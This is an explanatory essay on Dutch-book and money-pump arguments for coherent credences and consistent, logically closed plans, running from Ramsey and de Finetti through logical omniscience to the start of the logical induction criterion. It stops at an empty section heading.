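# Dutch-book and money-pump arguments for consistent and logically closed plans

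## Plans, beliefs and the form of the exploitation argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person who takes it, that together lose money whatever happens. A money pump is a series of trades, each allowed by the trader's preferences, that leaves her with something worse than she could have kept. Philosophers and decision theorists use both to argue for rules of rationality, for example that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, or that preferences must not run in a circle. They point out that a clever opponent can lead anyone who breaks the rule into a guaranteed loss. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's paper "Truth and Probability" (1926). Ramsey made the point only in passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show.

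People act on plans, which depend on their degrees of belief and preferences, but also on what they believe outright, what they assume for the occasion, and what they already intend. If vulnerability to a sure loss can show that someone's degrees of belief are irrational, perhaps it can also show that her outright beliefs, assumptions or intentions are.

### A weekend in Lyon

Nora's plan for a weekend in Lyon involves several different attitudes. She lives in Nancy, has booked a hotel room for Friday and Saturday night, intends to take the 14:10 train on Friday and change in Dijon, and has set aside 300 euros.

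She is fairly confident that the first train will reach Dijon in time for the connection. If we measure that confidence with a number between 0 and 1, say 0.8, that number is her *credence*. She also has *outright beliefs*, which have no degree attached, such as her belief that the hotel is near the station. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related, and on some views an outright belief is just a credence above a certain threshold.

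When Nora works out her budget, she takes for granted that she will need a taxi on arrival and sets aside 25 euros for it. She does not believe that she will need one. Her credence is about 0.3, and if her sister asked how she was getting to the hotel, she would say "on foot, probably". The taxi is a *plan-relative assumption*, something an agent takes for granted within one plan, whether or not she believes it in general. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this attitude acceptance in a context. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one setting and not in another where it is also relevant. He distinguishes acceptance from belief and also from mere supposition or pretence; Nora, for example, actually sets the money aside.

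An *intention* is a commitment to act. Nora's intention to catch the 14:10 settles a question about Friday afternoon, raises a new one about how to get from the office to the station, and rules out a meeting at two o'clock. She would also like to hear an opera on Saturday, but that is so far only a wish, and she doesn't have to fit the rest of her weekend around it. *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman 2017) says that plans settle practical questions, pose problems of means and filter the possible solutions. A *preference* compares options. Nora prefers a direct train to one with a change, at the same fare. Her *plan* is the whole set of steps that she treats as settled, including conditional ones, such as taking the coach if she misses the connection.

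### Consistency, closure and agglomeration

A set of attitudes is *consistent* if everything in it can be true together or, for intentions, if the agent can carry all of it out. It is *closed* if anyone who holds these attitudes also holds those whose contents follow from them. Closure combines single-premise closure, which covers what follows from one attitude alone, with *agglomeration*, which requires someone who holds two attitudes to hold a single attitude with their joint content. For example, someone who believes A and believes B must also believe A-and-B. These two conditions are enough for full closure because anything that follows from several beliefs follows from their conjunction.

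Nora can violate one requirement and meet the others. Suppose she believes that her train gets in at 19:40 and that the museum stays open until 22:00 on Fridays, but has never put the two together. Her beliefs are consistent, since both can be true, and she may have drawn every conclusion that follows from either one alone. But she violates agglomeration, because she lacks the joint belief and so hasn't concluded that she could go to the museum that evening. She would violate single-premise closure instead if she had joined all her beliefs together, including that the room is hers for Friday and Saturday night only, but had not concluded that she has no room on Sunday.

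Inconsistency is a different fault. Nora might intend to have dinner with her aunt in Dijon at eight on Friday and also intend to be at a concert in Lyon at eight. If she keeps the two intentions in separate calendars, she has also failed to agglomerate them. If she combined them into a single intention to do both, she would satisfy agglomeration but still be unable to carry it out. For outright beliefs, inconsistency and failure of closure are not fully independent. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so a person whose beliefs were inconsistent and fully closed would have to believe every proposition. Anyone who has inconsistent beliefs but does not believe every proposition therefore violates at least one half of closure.

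Closure in this sense constrains only what an agent holds, regardless of what she has deduced, and it is stronger than some principles with the same name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* gives a qualified version for knowledge, on which someone who knows one thing, correctly deduces another from it, and comes to believe the second by deducing it also knows the second. Nora does not violate that principle, because she has deduced nothing about Sunday.

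Credences need a separate word because they do not clash in the way that outright beliefs do. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.6 that she will make the connection and 0.6 that she will miss it. These credences do not contradict each other, but they add up to more than 1. Writers on probability call credences *coherent* when they obey the probability laws, and the word also applies naturally to preferences and plans that fit together as they should.

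### The argument in five steps

Those two credences of 0.6 are enough to show how the argument runs. A bookmaker sells Nora, for 6 euros, a ticket that pays 10 if she makes the connection. For another 6 he sells her a ticket that pays 10 if she misses it. She has paid 12 euros and will collect 10. Put generally:

1. The agent has a certain attitude (or lacks one that the rule demands).
2. The attitude disposes the agent to accept certain bets or trades.
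3. An opponent can combine these, since an agent who accepts each of them ends up with all of them.
4. The combination loses for certain.
5. An agent who is open to such a loss is irrational.

In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek states the version for credences with four premises: credences match betting prices; prices that violate the probability laws allow a Dutch book (a mathematical theorem); anyone with such prices is open to a sure loss; and anyone open to a sure loss is irrational. The third premise relies on an unstated assumption about adding bets together, so it helps to make the combining a separate step.

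Doubts about step 1 concern whether the agent has the attitude in a definite enough form. It is not obvious that Nora's confidence in the connection is 0.6 rather than 0.55, or that she could tell. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, holds that she must be able to tell. An exploiter who knows more than his victim can take money from a fully rational person, so his success shows that she is irrational only if he knows no more than she does. He must know her credences to design the bets, so she must know them too. Hájek sees less need for this condition, because a bumbling or kindly bookmaker could sell the same bets by accident, and inside knowledge does not help anyone construct a loss that comes *whatever* happens. Hájek seems to be right about bets placed all at once. The condition matters more in a series of trades over time, because it implies that the agent knows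 which offers are coming and may be able to avoid them.

Step 2 infers a willingness to trade from a state of mind, and that inference can fail. In Hájek's example, someone who needs one more dollar for the bus may gamble at odds that do not reflect her credence. Rabinowicz raises a more awkward difficulty. Agents are usually expected to bet at their credences because such bets have an expected value of zero by their own lights. But this presupposes that they follow standard expected utility theory, and the argument is aimed at people who violate that theory's basic assumptions. The inference is weaker still for plans. Nora takes the taxi for granted in her budget, but she would certainly not pay 10 euros for a ticket that returns 10 euros if she needs a taxi. Her intention to catch the 14:10 has no price attached to it.

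Step 3 relies on what Hájek and others call the package principle, which says that the value an agent puts on a collection of bets is the sum of the values she puts on each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A man has four dollars and needs two of them for the bus. He might gladly take either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but sensibly refuse to take both. Rabinowicz builds his whole account on this step. If Nora is offered both tickets as a single purchase, she will see that it means paying 12 euros for 10. She loses only if she decides about each ticket on its own, which Rabinowicz calls being disunified. Offers that arrive on different days are harder to treat as one decision, because she would have to choose the whole course in advance and then keep to it (philosophers call a version of this resolute choice). He concludes that the arguments give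 conditional advice, which is to satisfy these constraints if you are going to make your decisions separately. On that view, coherence is a worthwhile precaution for anybody who lacks the time or self-control to decide everything together.

The difficulty with step 4 is what "for certain" means. Water is H₂O in every possible world, so a bet against it cannot win, but Hájek thinks that a person with limited evidence may rationally be less than sure of it. A loss may also be certain even though no one, including the agent, can work out that it is. Some arguments establish only a *weak Dutch book*, a set of acceptable bets that can lose and can never gain, rather than a sure loss. An agent who is certain that the losing case will not arise may be unconcerned by such a book.

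Step 5, the inference from being open to a loss to being irrational, needs at least one more premise. If coherent agents were also open to sure losses, the losses would be no reason to become coherent. Hájek compares this to the fact that anyone who violates a rule will eventually die, which is no reason to obey the rule because those who obey it will die too. For credences and finite sets of bets, a second theorem shows that coherent agents are not open to sure losses, but each new kind of attitude needs its own version of that theorem. A sure loss is also not always the worst prospect, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

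### Harm or symptom

The assessment of step 5 depends on why the loss is supposed to matter. On the harm reading, it matters because losing money is bad for the agent, and coherence protects her from it. This is the plainer reading, but it makes the argument depend on the agent's surroundings. Nora may never meet a bookmaker who wants to exploit her, and if she does, she can walk away. Hájek compares the mere possibility of being exploited to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which only people who go to Venice face and which doesn't give anyone much reason to stay at home. Harm to the agent also doesn't show a fault in her beliefs. David Christensen, another philosopher of probability, imagines a Bayesian Thought Police who torture everyone with incoherent credences. Incoherence would then be very imprudent, but the torture wouldn't show that it was bad reasoning.

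On the symptom reading, the loss only reveals a fault that Nora already has, and she would have it even if no bookmaker existed or she refused to bet. Her two tickets together are worth exactly 10 euros, however the trains run. She values them at 10 euros when someone describes them as a single sum, but at 12 when they are offered as two tickets. Ramsey seems to have had something like this in mind, since he wrote that such a person's choice would depend on the form in which the options came, "which would be absurd". Brad Armendt, a later defender of the argument, calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency".

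The symptom reading has this independence only if the agent values the *same* thing twice, and anyone who rejects the package principle will deny that two tickets taken singly are the same thing as the pair. The reading also fits some cases badly. A person who is not quite sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, because she has not heard that it has a proof, breaks the probability laws on the usual strict formulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry denies that she need be making two conflicting valuations of anything. The entry concludes that, given idealising assumptions, the argument does expose a defect, but in credences together with the way the agent uses them to value options, not in credences alone. That conclusion is reasonable, and it implies a difficulty for plans. Where an attitude does not affect the valuing of options in any fixed way, as with Nora's taxi, it is hard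 to say what the contradictory valuation would be, and a defender of consistency may have to fall back on harm or appeal to something else, as Bratman does. He grants that there are pragmatic reasons for being the kind of agent who plans, but thinks that they do not fully explain why the norms bind in a particular case, so he also appeals to the conditions under which an agent governs herself.

### Ought and will

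Both readings concern how agents ought to be. People sometimes draw a different conclusion from the same arguments, that agents under pressure *will* become coherent, because they will either learn from their losses or be ruined by them. This prediction could be false even if every step above were sound. An agent suffers the sure loss in a Dutch book only if the bets are actually placed and settled. An incoherent agent may never be offered those bets, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of each one would give her a sure gain.

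For the prediction to hold, there must be opponents who look for incoherence and can find it, the agent must be unable to refuse their offers, and her losses must outweigh the burden of repairing the incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a setting that comes close, in which an agent must post odds and bet at them against an opponent who exploits every opportunity, so incoherent odds are ruinous. But even there, the threat of loss gives her a direct reason to change only her odds, and affects her beliefs only indirectly. Suppose she must post odds on a statement that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she has no idea which. She does better to post 1 or 0 and hope she is right, because she is certain to lose to a competent opponent if she posts anything in between. Her actual confidence can stay at one half, in line with her evidence.

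## Betting prices that contradict each other

After reading a weather website, Nora has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain in Lyon on Saturday morning. An hour later, she reads another website and, while keeping the first credence, forms a credence of 0.5 that it will rain there at some point on Saturday. If it rains on Saturday morning, it rains on Saturday, so she is less confident of a consequence than of the statement it follows from.

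If these were outright beliefs, single-premise closure would require her to believe that it would rain on Saturday if she believed that it would rain on Saturday morning. For degrees of belief, the requirement is that when P entails Q, credence in Q must be at least as high as credence in P. Christensen (1996) similarly suggests in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* that if it is irrational to believe P and disbelieve "P or Q", then it is irrational in much the same way to be more confident of P than of "P or Q".

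Let P be the statement that it rains on Saturday morning, and Q the statement that it rains on Saturday. Nora buys a ticket from a bookmaker for 60 cents that pays her 1 euro if P is true. She also sells him a ticket for 50 cents that pays him 1 euro if Q is true. The two trades leave her 10 cents down before the weekend starts.

| Saturday's weather | Prices paid and received | Ticket on P | Ticket on Q | Net result |
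|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the morning | −0.10 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Dry morning, rain later | −0.10 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.10 |
| No rain | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

She would gain 90 cents if it rained on Saturday morning but not on Saturday, which cannot happen. She is indifferent to bets priced exactly at her credences, but the bookmaker could instead charge her 57 cents for the ticket on P and pay her 53 cents for the one on Q. She would then consider each bet a good deal and still lose at least 4 cents.

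### The theorem and its converse

Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently connected losses like these with the laws of probability. De Finetti identified a person's degrees of belief with her betting prices. Skyrms's *Coherence* retells de Finetti's argument with a contract that pays a pound of gold if a statement is true and nothing otherwise. Your personal probability for the statement is the contract's worth to you in pounds of gold. Ramsey characterised degrees of belief through preferences between options, and measured the stakes in "ultimate values" rather than money. He saw the laws of probability as extending formal logic to partial belief.

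Writing c(A) for an agent's credence in A, the laws are:

1. c(A) is never negative.
2. If A is true in every possible case, c(A) = 1.
3. If A and B are never true together, c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B).

The *Dutch book theorem* states that if an agent's betting prices violate any of these axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which she loses whatever happens. The proof assumes that she will buy or sell a ticket at the price that matches her credence.

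Breaking either of the first two axioms would lose Nora money on a single ticket. If her price for a ticket were minus 10 cents, she would pay someone 10 cents to take it and lose that money whatever happened. If she priced a ticket on a logical truth at 95 cents, she would sell it for 95 cents and then have to pay out a euro. If she priced it at 1.05 euros, she would buy it and get only a euro back. So her credence in every logical truth must be exactly 1, including those nobody has told her about, which no human reasoner manages.

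The argument for additivity, the third axiom, uses three tickets. Suppose that A and B exclude each other, and that Nora's prices are p for a ticket on A, q for one on B and r for one on "A or B". If r is less than p + q, the bookmaker sells her the separate tickets and buys the ticket on "A or B" from her. She has paid p + q and received r. If A turns out true, she collects 1 euro on her ticket and pays 1 euro on his, and the same happens if B is true. If neither is true, no ticket pays out. So she loses p + q − r in every case. If r is greater than p + q, he reverses all three trades and she loses r − (p + q).

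Graded closure follows from these axioms. If P entails Q, then Q is true exactly when either P is true or Q is true without P, and these two possibilities exclude each other. Additivity therefore gives c(Q) = c(P) + c(Q without P). Since c(Q without P) cannot be negative, c(Q) cannot be lower than c(P). In Nora's case, "Q without P" means that it rains, but only after the morning. If she priced a ticket on that at 20 cents, the bookmaker could sell it to her along with the others, and she would lose exactly 30 cents in all three cases. In the table above, she loses an extra euro when the rain comes late because she doesn't hold that ticket.

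Agglomeration has no equally strong graded form. If Nora has a credence of 0.9 that Saturday will be dry and 0.9 that Sunday will be, the axioms allow her credence in a dry weekend to be as low as 0.8. Each time she joins two statements, her credence in the result can be lower than her credence in either one, whereas her credence in a consequence of a single statement must be at least as high as her credence in that statement.

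The argument also requires that coherent agents be safe from sure losses. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved this for finite sets of bets in 1955, a result known as the *converse Dutch book theorem*. At coherent prices, every ticket costs its average payout, weighted by the agent's credences, so every bet, and every finite set of bets, has an expected value of zero. A set of bets that lost in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so no such set exists.

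The converse depends on how we state the axioms. If the second one requires certainty only in the truths of propositional logic, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, someone could obey all three and still lose for certain by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over". The limit to finitely many bets also matters. Hájek reports a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. For each piece, she does better to take it, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from the Garden. The three philosophers conclude that a perfectly rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

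### From credences to prices

Both theorems are about prices, and two further assumptions connect them with belief. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) distinguishes the price an agent ought to pay for a bet on a single proposition from the price she ought to pay for a book of bets.

Even the price of a single bet can differ from a person's credence. Nobody can settle a bet on a statement that nobody can verify, so its price is weak evidence of credence. Buying and selling a bet may also differ in value because, as Darrell Rowbottom has pointed out, the seller has the money now and may have to pay later, which is often better than paying now and perhaps collecting later.

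Brian Hedden found a more serious problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. The usual calculation of the expected value of a ticket on H weights the gain by c(H) and the loss by 1 − c(H). The argument needs a reason for the agent to use 1 − c(H) rather than her actual credence that H is false. The two are equal if she is coherent, but the argument can't assume that she is, because it is supposed to show that she should be.

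The difference can decide whether a Dutch book exists. In the earlier case, Nora has a credence of 0.6 that she will make her connection and 0.6 that she will miss it. Suppose she uses both numbers to assess a 1-euro ticket on making it, priced at 60 cents. She weights a gain of 40 cents by 0.6 and a loss of 60 cents by 0.6, which comes to minus 12 cents, so she refuses. Her weighted gains and losses balance at a price of 50 cents, both for this ticket and for the one on missing the connection. At 50 cents each, the two tickets can't be combined into a sure loss, even though her credences are still incoherent.

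Her rain credences are different. Suppose she has a credence of 0.4 in a dry morning and 0.5 in a dry Saturday. Each pair of weights then adds up to 1, both ways of calculating give the same prices, and the bookmaker's original book works.

### Adding bets together

The price of a whole book depends on the package principle, which already failed for the man who needed two of his four dollars for the bus. Hájek adds a case in which placing one bet changes the value of another, even though each may be fair on its own. He is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics. If he bets on Labour, he should become less confident about her mood, so a bet that she is in a good mood is worth less to him.

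Hájek explains why we can't set such cases aside by counting only sets of bets that don't interfere with each other. An agent might violate the probability laws only for propositions where bets do interfere. There would then be no Dutch book against her in the restricted sense, so the theorem would be false. If we restricted the conclusion instead, the argument would no longer count against all incoherent credences, as it was meant to.

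Letting money measure value raises a similar difficulty. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, so that nobody's needs or fears would distort the prices, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Another option is to pay the bets in units of utility. Utilities usually come from a representation theorem, which shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected utility with some probability function. But as Hájek observes, that already gives an argument for the probability laws, and the Dutch book may then be unnecessary.

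The argument for graded closure needs much weaker assumptions than this. The ticket on a rainy Saturday pays whenever the ticket on a rainy morning pays, and also if the rain comes later. Anyone who prefers more money to less should value the Saturday ticket at least as highly, but Nora values it 10 cents lower. If she owned it, she would be willing to pay a cent to exchange it for the morning ticket, and whatever the weather she would end up at least a cent worse off than if she had kept it. Because this is a single trade, the argument doesn't depend on whether the values of separate bets add up, or on whether a second euro is worth as much to her as the first. It still assumes that her credences determine which ticket she prefers. The case against being less confident of a consequence than of its premise is therefore stronger than the general case for additivity.

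### Books that win for certain

If the bookmaker reverses both of his original trades, Nora sells the ticket on P for 60 cents and buys the ticket on Q for 50. She then gains 10 cents if it rains in the morning or stays dry all day, and 110 cents if it rains only later. Reversing the trades in any Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain, so anyone who violates the axioms is open to both. Hájek calls the reversed set of bets a Czech book. A coherent agent cannot get one at exactly fair prices, because a set of bets that won in every case would have a positive expected value. We could therefore construct a "Czech book argument" that has the same structure as the Dutch book argument but concludes that rational people *ought* to violate the laws of probability.

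According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hájek's repair is to assume that agents should accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent agent can then make sure gains too. If her credence is 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, and someone offers her a ticket on each that pays 1 euro and costs 40 cents, she should buy both and gain 20 cents however the coin lands. She is still safe from sure losses, because a set of bets whose expected values are all zero or better cannot lose in every case. An incoherent agent remains open to sure losses. Incoherence therefore no longer gives an agent any advantage that coherent agents lack, and the two arguments are no longer symmetrical.

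This repair answers the Czech book argument, but it doesn't show that incoherence is bad for anyone in particular.

### The loss as a sign of a defect

Christensen takes the loss as a symptom, but disagrees with Ramsey and de Finetti about where the fault lies. They defined degrees of belief by preferences, so for them incoherence was a conflict among preferences. Christensen places the fault in the degrees of belief themselves, and asks us to imagine agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", there would surely be something wrong with its beliefs.

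He also argues against building preferences into belief. On some theories, a state counts as a strong belief in P partly because of what it causes, including a willingness to pay for a prize that depends on P. But a strong belief in P should also cause a strong belief in "P or Q". People who worry about incoherence already accept that this second connection can fail, so they need a reason to insist that the connection with preferences can't.

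Christensen therefore proposes a looser relation, in which credences *sanction* bets as fair. For example, a credence of 2/3 sanctions a bet at 2:1. Someone with that credence may have good reasons not to risk 200 dollars against the bookmaker's 100, such as a dislike of risk, but other things being equal she should judge the bet fair. If we can work out how to inflict a sure loss from a set of odds alone, something is wrong with the odds. If one person's beliefs sanction all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs too.

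Critics replied that beliefs may justify each of two bets without justifying both together. In 2004 Christensen restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He then extended the result to everyone, arguing that the fault lay in the beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia rejects this extension because a simple agent's beliefs justify the bets only together with its unusual preferences, and the same beliefs might be harmless in someone with other preferences.

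That objection seems right about the general argument. Christensen's example of an agent without preferences is still convincing, and that agent has exactly the fault that Nora has. But the example convinces before anyone mentions a bet, so it persuades mostly through our intuition about belief. Christensen doesn't claim a conclusive proof. He thinks the bets support the probability laws by showing that the laws fit with other things we find plausible about reasoning.

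### Losing under every interpretation

A person can also be open to a Dutch book without seeming irrational. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, but who has a credence of only 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. A bookmaker gives her 80 pence in return for a promise to pay him a pound if her credence is 0.75. It is, so she loses 20 pence. Her credences guarantee both that she will accept the bet and that she will lose it. But it seems too much to demand that a coherent person know her own credences perfectly.

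Mahtani's solution models incoherence on logical inconsistency. The sentence "All pencils are fish" is false but consistent, because it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. It is inconsistent with "There is a pencil that is not a fish", because no reinterpretation makes both sentences true. Similarly, Mahtani proposes that an agent is incoherent if and only if she would accept a set of bets that loses under *every* interpretation of the sentences involved, keeping the meanings of logical words such as "not" and "all" fixed.

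Alan has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. He is incoherent because he pays £1.10 for two tickets, one on each claim, and gets back £1 whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean. Charlotte is not incoherent, because if we reinterpret "credence" to mean half of a person's credence, the sentence about her becomes false and she keeps the 80 pence.

The proposal handles Charlotte well, but it makes coherence depend on how we analyse sentences. If we treat "Saturday morning" as a single name, we can reinterpret it to mean Sunday. It could then rain on "Saturday morning" but not on Saturday, and Nora would make 90 cents. She would therefore count as coherent, even though she is less confident of a rainy Saturday than of a rainy Saturday morning. If we analyse the sentence as saying that some rain will fall on Saturday and in the morning, the entailment holds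 under every interpretation and she is incoherent again. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that a wall is red all over and 0.6 that it is green all over would also count as coherent, since a change in the meaning of "green" could make both sentences true.

The criterion can also be too strict. Mahtani concedes that it may face a problem that the philosopher John Etchemendy raised for the corresponding definition of logical validity. The sentence "There are at least two things" contains only logical vocabulary, so nothing in it can be reinterpreted. It is true, so someone with a credence of 0.6 in it will sell a ticket on it for 60 pence and lose under every interpretation. She is badly deluded, but it is hard to see why she must be incoherent. A possible remedy is to restrict what the bookmaker may know about the world.

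Mahtani later drew a much more sceptical conclusion in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*. A "guaranteed" loss can mean a loss in every possible world, in every world where the agent has her actual credences, or under every interpretation, and who is open to such a loss depends on the reading. For example, George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on a standard view of names there is no possible world in which he was somebody else. A reader who is less than certain that Orwell was Blair therefore faces a sure loss on the first reading, but not if we count every world that is possible for all she knows. Mahtani finds problems with combining the readings, with accepting the verdicts of all of them, and with choosing a single correct one, and concludes that Dutch book theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality.

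That conclusion is hardest to accept where the readings agree. Someone who is more confident that it will be wet and windy than that it will be wet can lose money in every ordinary possible world, under every interpretation of "wet" and "windy". We could excuse her only by counting impossible worlds in which it is wet and windy but not wet.

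## A reasoner who cannot see every consequence

Impossible worlds are a better excuse for mispricing a bet when the impossibility is hard to see. Suppose Nora prices a ticket that pays 1 euro if the millionth decimal digit of pi is 7. She has no reason to favour any of the ten digits, so she sets the price at 10 cents. Arithmetic fixes the digit, so it is the same in every possible world, and 10 cents is the wrong price in all of them. The digit is 1, and a bookmaker who has computed it sells her the ticket and keeps the 10 cents. If the digit had been 7, he would have bought the ticket from her and made 90 cents.

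She would be safe from a Dutch book only if her credence were exactly 0. The general requirement, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*, is that a rational person be certain of every logical truth (here including the truths of arithmetic) and never be more confident of a statement than of anything that follows from it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how odd this is with another digit of pi, the 87,653rd. If that digit is a 7, then the statement that it is a 7 follows from "1 + 1 = 2", because a logical truth follows from anything. A coherent person would then have to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

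### Ignorance or incoherence

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the philosopher Ellery Eells complained in 1990 that the standard Dutch book argument is implausibly strong, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that someone doesn't in order to make a book against her.

Her loss therefore seems to come from ignorance alone. A bookmaker who has peeked at a tossed coin can also pick the winning side every time, and nobody concludes that 50 cents was an irrational price for heads. Rabinowicz's ban on better-informed exploiters rules out both cases. Hájek would separate them, because the coin could have landed the other way, whereas Nora loses whatever happens. But this difference doesn't help Nora, because she can see neither the digit nor the coin.

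Her other prices are a better guide to whether she has made a mistake. Suppose she prices a ticket on each of the ten possible digits at 10 cents. The ten tickets cost 1 euro together and exactly one of them pays, so nobody can combine them into a sure loss for her without knowing something about pi. If she priced them at 11 cents each, anyone could sell her all ten for 1.10 euros and pay out 1 euro. That sure loss shows a fault in her prices, because arranging it requires only what Nora already knows. The loss on the single ticket shows only that the bookmaker has done a calculation she hasn't.

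### Worlds she has not ruled out

Working out a consequence may not be worth the effort. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012), first published in 1967, opens with the complaint that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could fully comply with the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, proposed relaxing the theory. Pettigrew (2020) explains and develops the idea behind his proposal in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*.

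Whether a loss is certain depends on which worlds we count. If we counted only the actual world, every losing bet would be irrational, which is absurd. If we count exactly the logically possible worlds, we get the usual probability laws and, with them, logical omniscience. Hacking suggested counting the worlds that are *personally possible* for the agent, meaning those she has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Nora hasn't ruled out a world in which the digit is 7. She would gain 90 cents there, so on this count, her ticket is not a sure loss.

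De Finetti proved that, for any set of worlds, an agent is safe from a Dutch book relative to those worlds if and only if her credences are a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) that her statements have in them. Pettigrew calls the resulting rule Personal Probabilism.

Suppose Nora also prices a ticket that pays if the digit is a prime number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Only 3 and 7 fit this description, but she hasn't noticed. Personal Probabilism lets her price this ticket at 5 cents, even though she prices the tickets on 3 and on 7 at 10 cents each. When she notices, she rules out every world in which the digit fits the description but isn't 3 or 7, or is 3 or 7 but doesn't fit the description. The price of the new ticket must then equal the sum of the other two prices. Her credences about the rain in Lyon still violate the rule, because she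 knows that Saturday morning is part of Saturday.

It also constrains how she changes her mind. In Pettigrew's example, someone has a credence of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", and is about to learn from a truth table whether A and B are both true. These credences fit a weight of 2/12 on the world where both are true, 1/12 on the world where only A is, 6/12 on the world where only B is and 3/12 on the world where neither is. If she learns that they are not both true, she should delete the first world and scale up the others, which gives credences of 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". If her plan for updating fits no such assignment of weights, there are bets she would accept now, and others she would accept after learning, that together lose in every world she now considers possible.

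One objection is that the original problem returns, because a statement might be true in every world Nora has not ruled out without her realising it, and the rule would then require her to be certain of it. Pettigrew replies that this cannot happen, since she herself must have ruled out the worlds in which it is false. This reply seems to overlook that she can rule out worlds in separate steps without noticing what the steps jointly imply. Suppose there are forty trains, and Nora learns, one at a time, that each train after the first will be late if the one before it is late. She then learns that the first is late. If she understands the word "if", she has now ruled out every world in which the fortieth train is on time. But she did so in forty separate steps, and she may not have followed the chain to its end. The rule allows her to be uncertain of the conclusion if she has not learned all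 the premises, but once she has, it requires her to be certain even if she has not put them together.

The opposite worry is that the rule excuses laziness, because someone who never reasons at all rules out very little. Pettigrew answers, as Hacking had, with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If information is free, an agent who will update on it properly never expects it to make her decision worse, and she expects it to make her decision better if it might change her choice. If it isn't free, she should get it whenever the expected improvement outweighs what she gives up to get it.

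In the digit example, suppose Nora may buy or sell one ticket at 10 cents. Without knowing the digit, she expects to gain nothing from either. If she found out the digit first, she would buy if it was a 7 and gain 90 cents, and otherwise sell and gain 10. By her own credences, finding out is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 cents, so she is irrational to stay ignorant if it would take less than 18 cents' worth of effort. With pencil and paper it would take far more, but a laptop with the right program could do it in seconds. A reasoner who could do all reasoning without effort would have to be logically omniscient to be rational, so Pettigrew keeps the old requirement for ideal agents.

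This is a sensible account of when ignorance is a fault, but it gives little guidance on what an ignorant person should believe. Nora would still satisfy Personal Probabilism if, for no reason, she priced the ticket on 7 at 99 cents and split the remaining cent among the other nine digits.

### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wanted a standard that would favour 10 cents over 99 before anyone had computed the digit. They kept the idea of a Dutch book but limited the bookmaker's computing power and let him trade for ever. Their setting has these parts:

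1. A *market* gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1 dollar on each day. A share is like one of Nora's tickets, with a payout of 1 dollar, and its price stands for the reasoner's credence.
2. A *deductive process* lists more and more theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might have listed everything that has a proof of at most *n* characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic.
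3. A *trader* is a program that takes in the day's number and all prices so far, including today's, and issues orders to buy and sell. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices.

We value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true by considering every world that the theorems listed so far leave open. These worlds resemble Hacking's personally possible worlds, except that "and", "or" and "not" always keep their usual meanings in them. Let V(*n*, *w*) be the total value in world *w*, including cash, of everything the trader has bought and sold up to day *n*. The trader *exploits* the market if, across all days *n* and all worlds *w* still open on day *n*, V(*n*, *w*) has a lower bound but no upper bound.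 The market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and the reasoner whose credences the market represents is then a *logical inductor*.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the most the trader could ever have lost is the $4.50 it had spent by day 9. From day 10 on, every share it holds is worth $1 in all the remaining worlds, so the trader exploits the market by gaining another 50 cents each day without end.

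A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B has a proof. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars. Once the theorem is on the list, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world. This is an ordinary Dutch book, and a trader who could repeat it forever would exploit the market.

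### What the criterion guarantees

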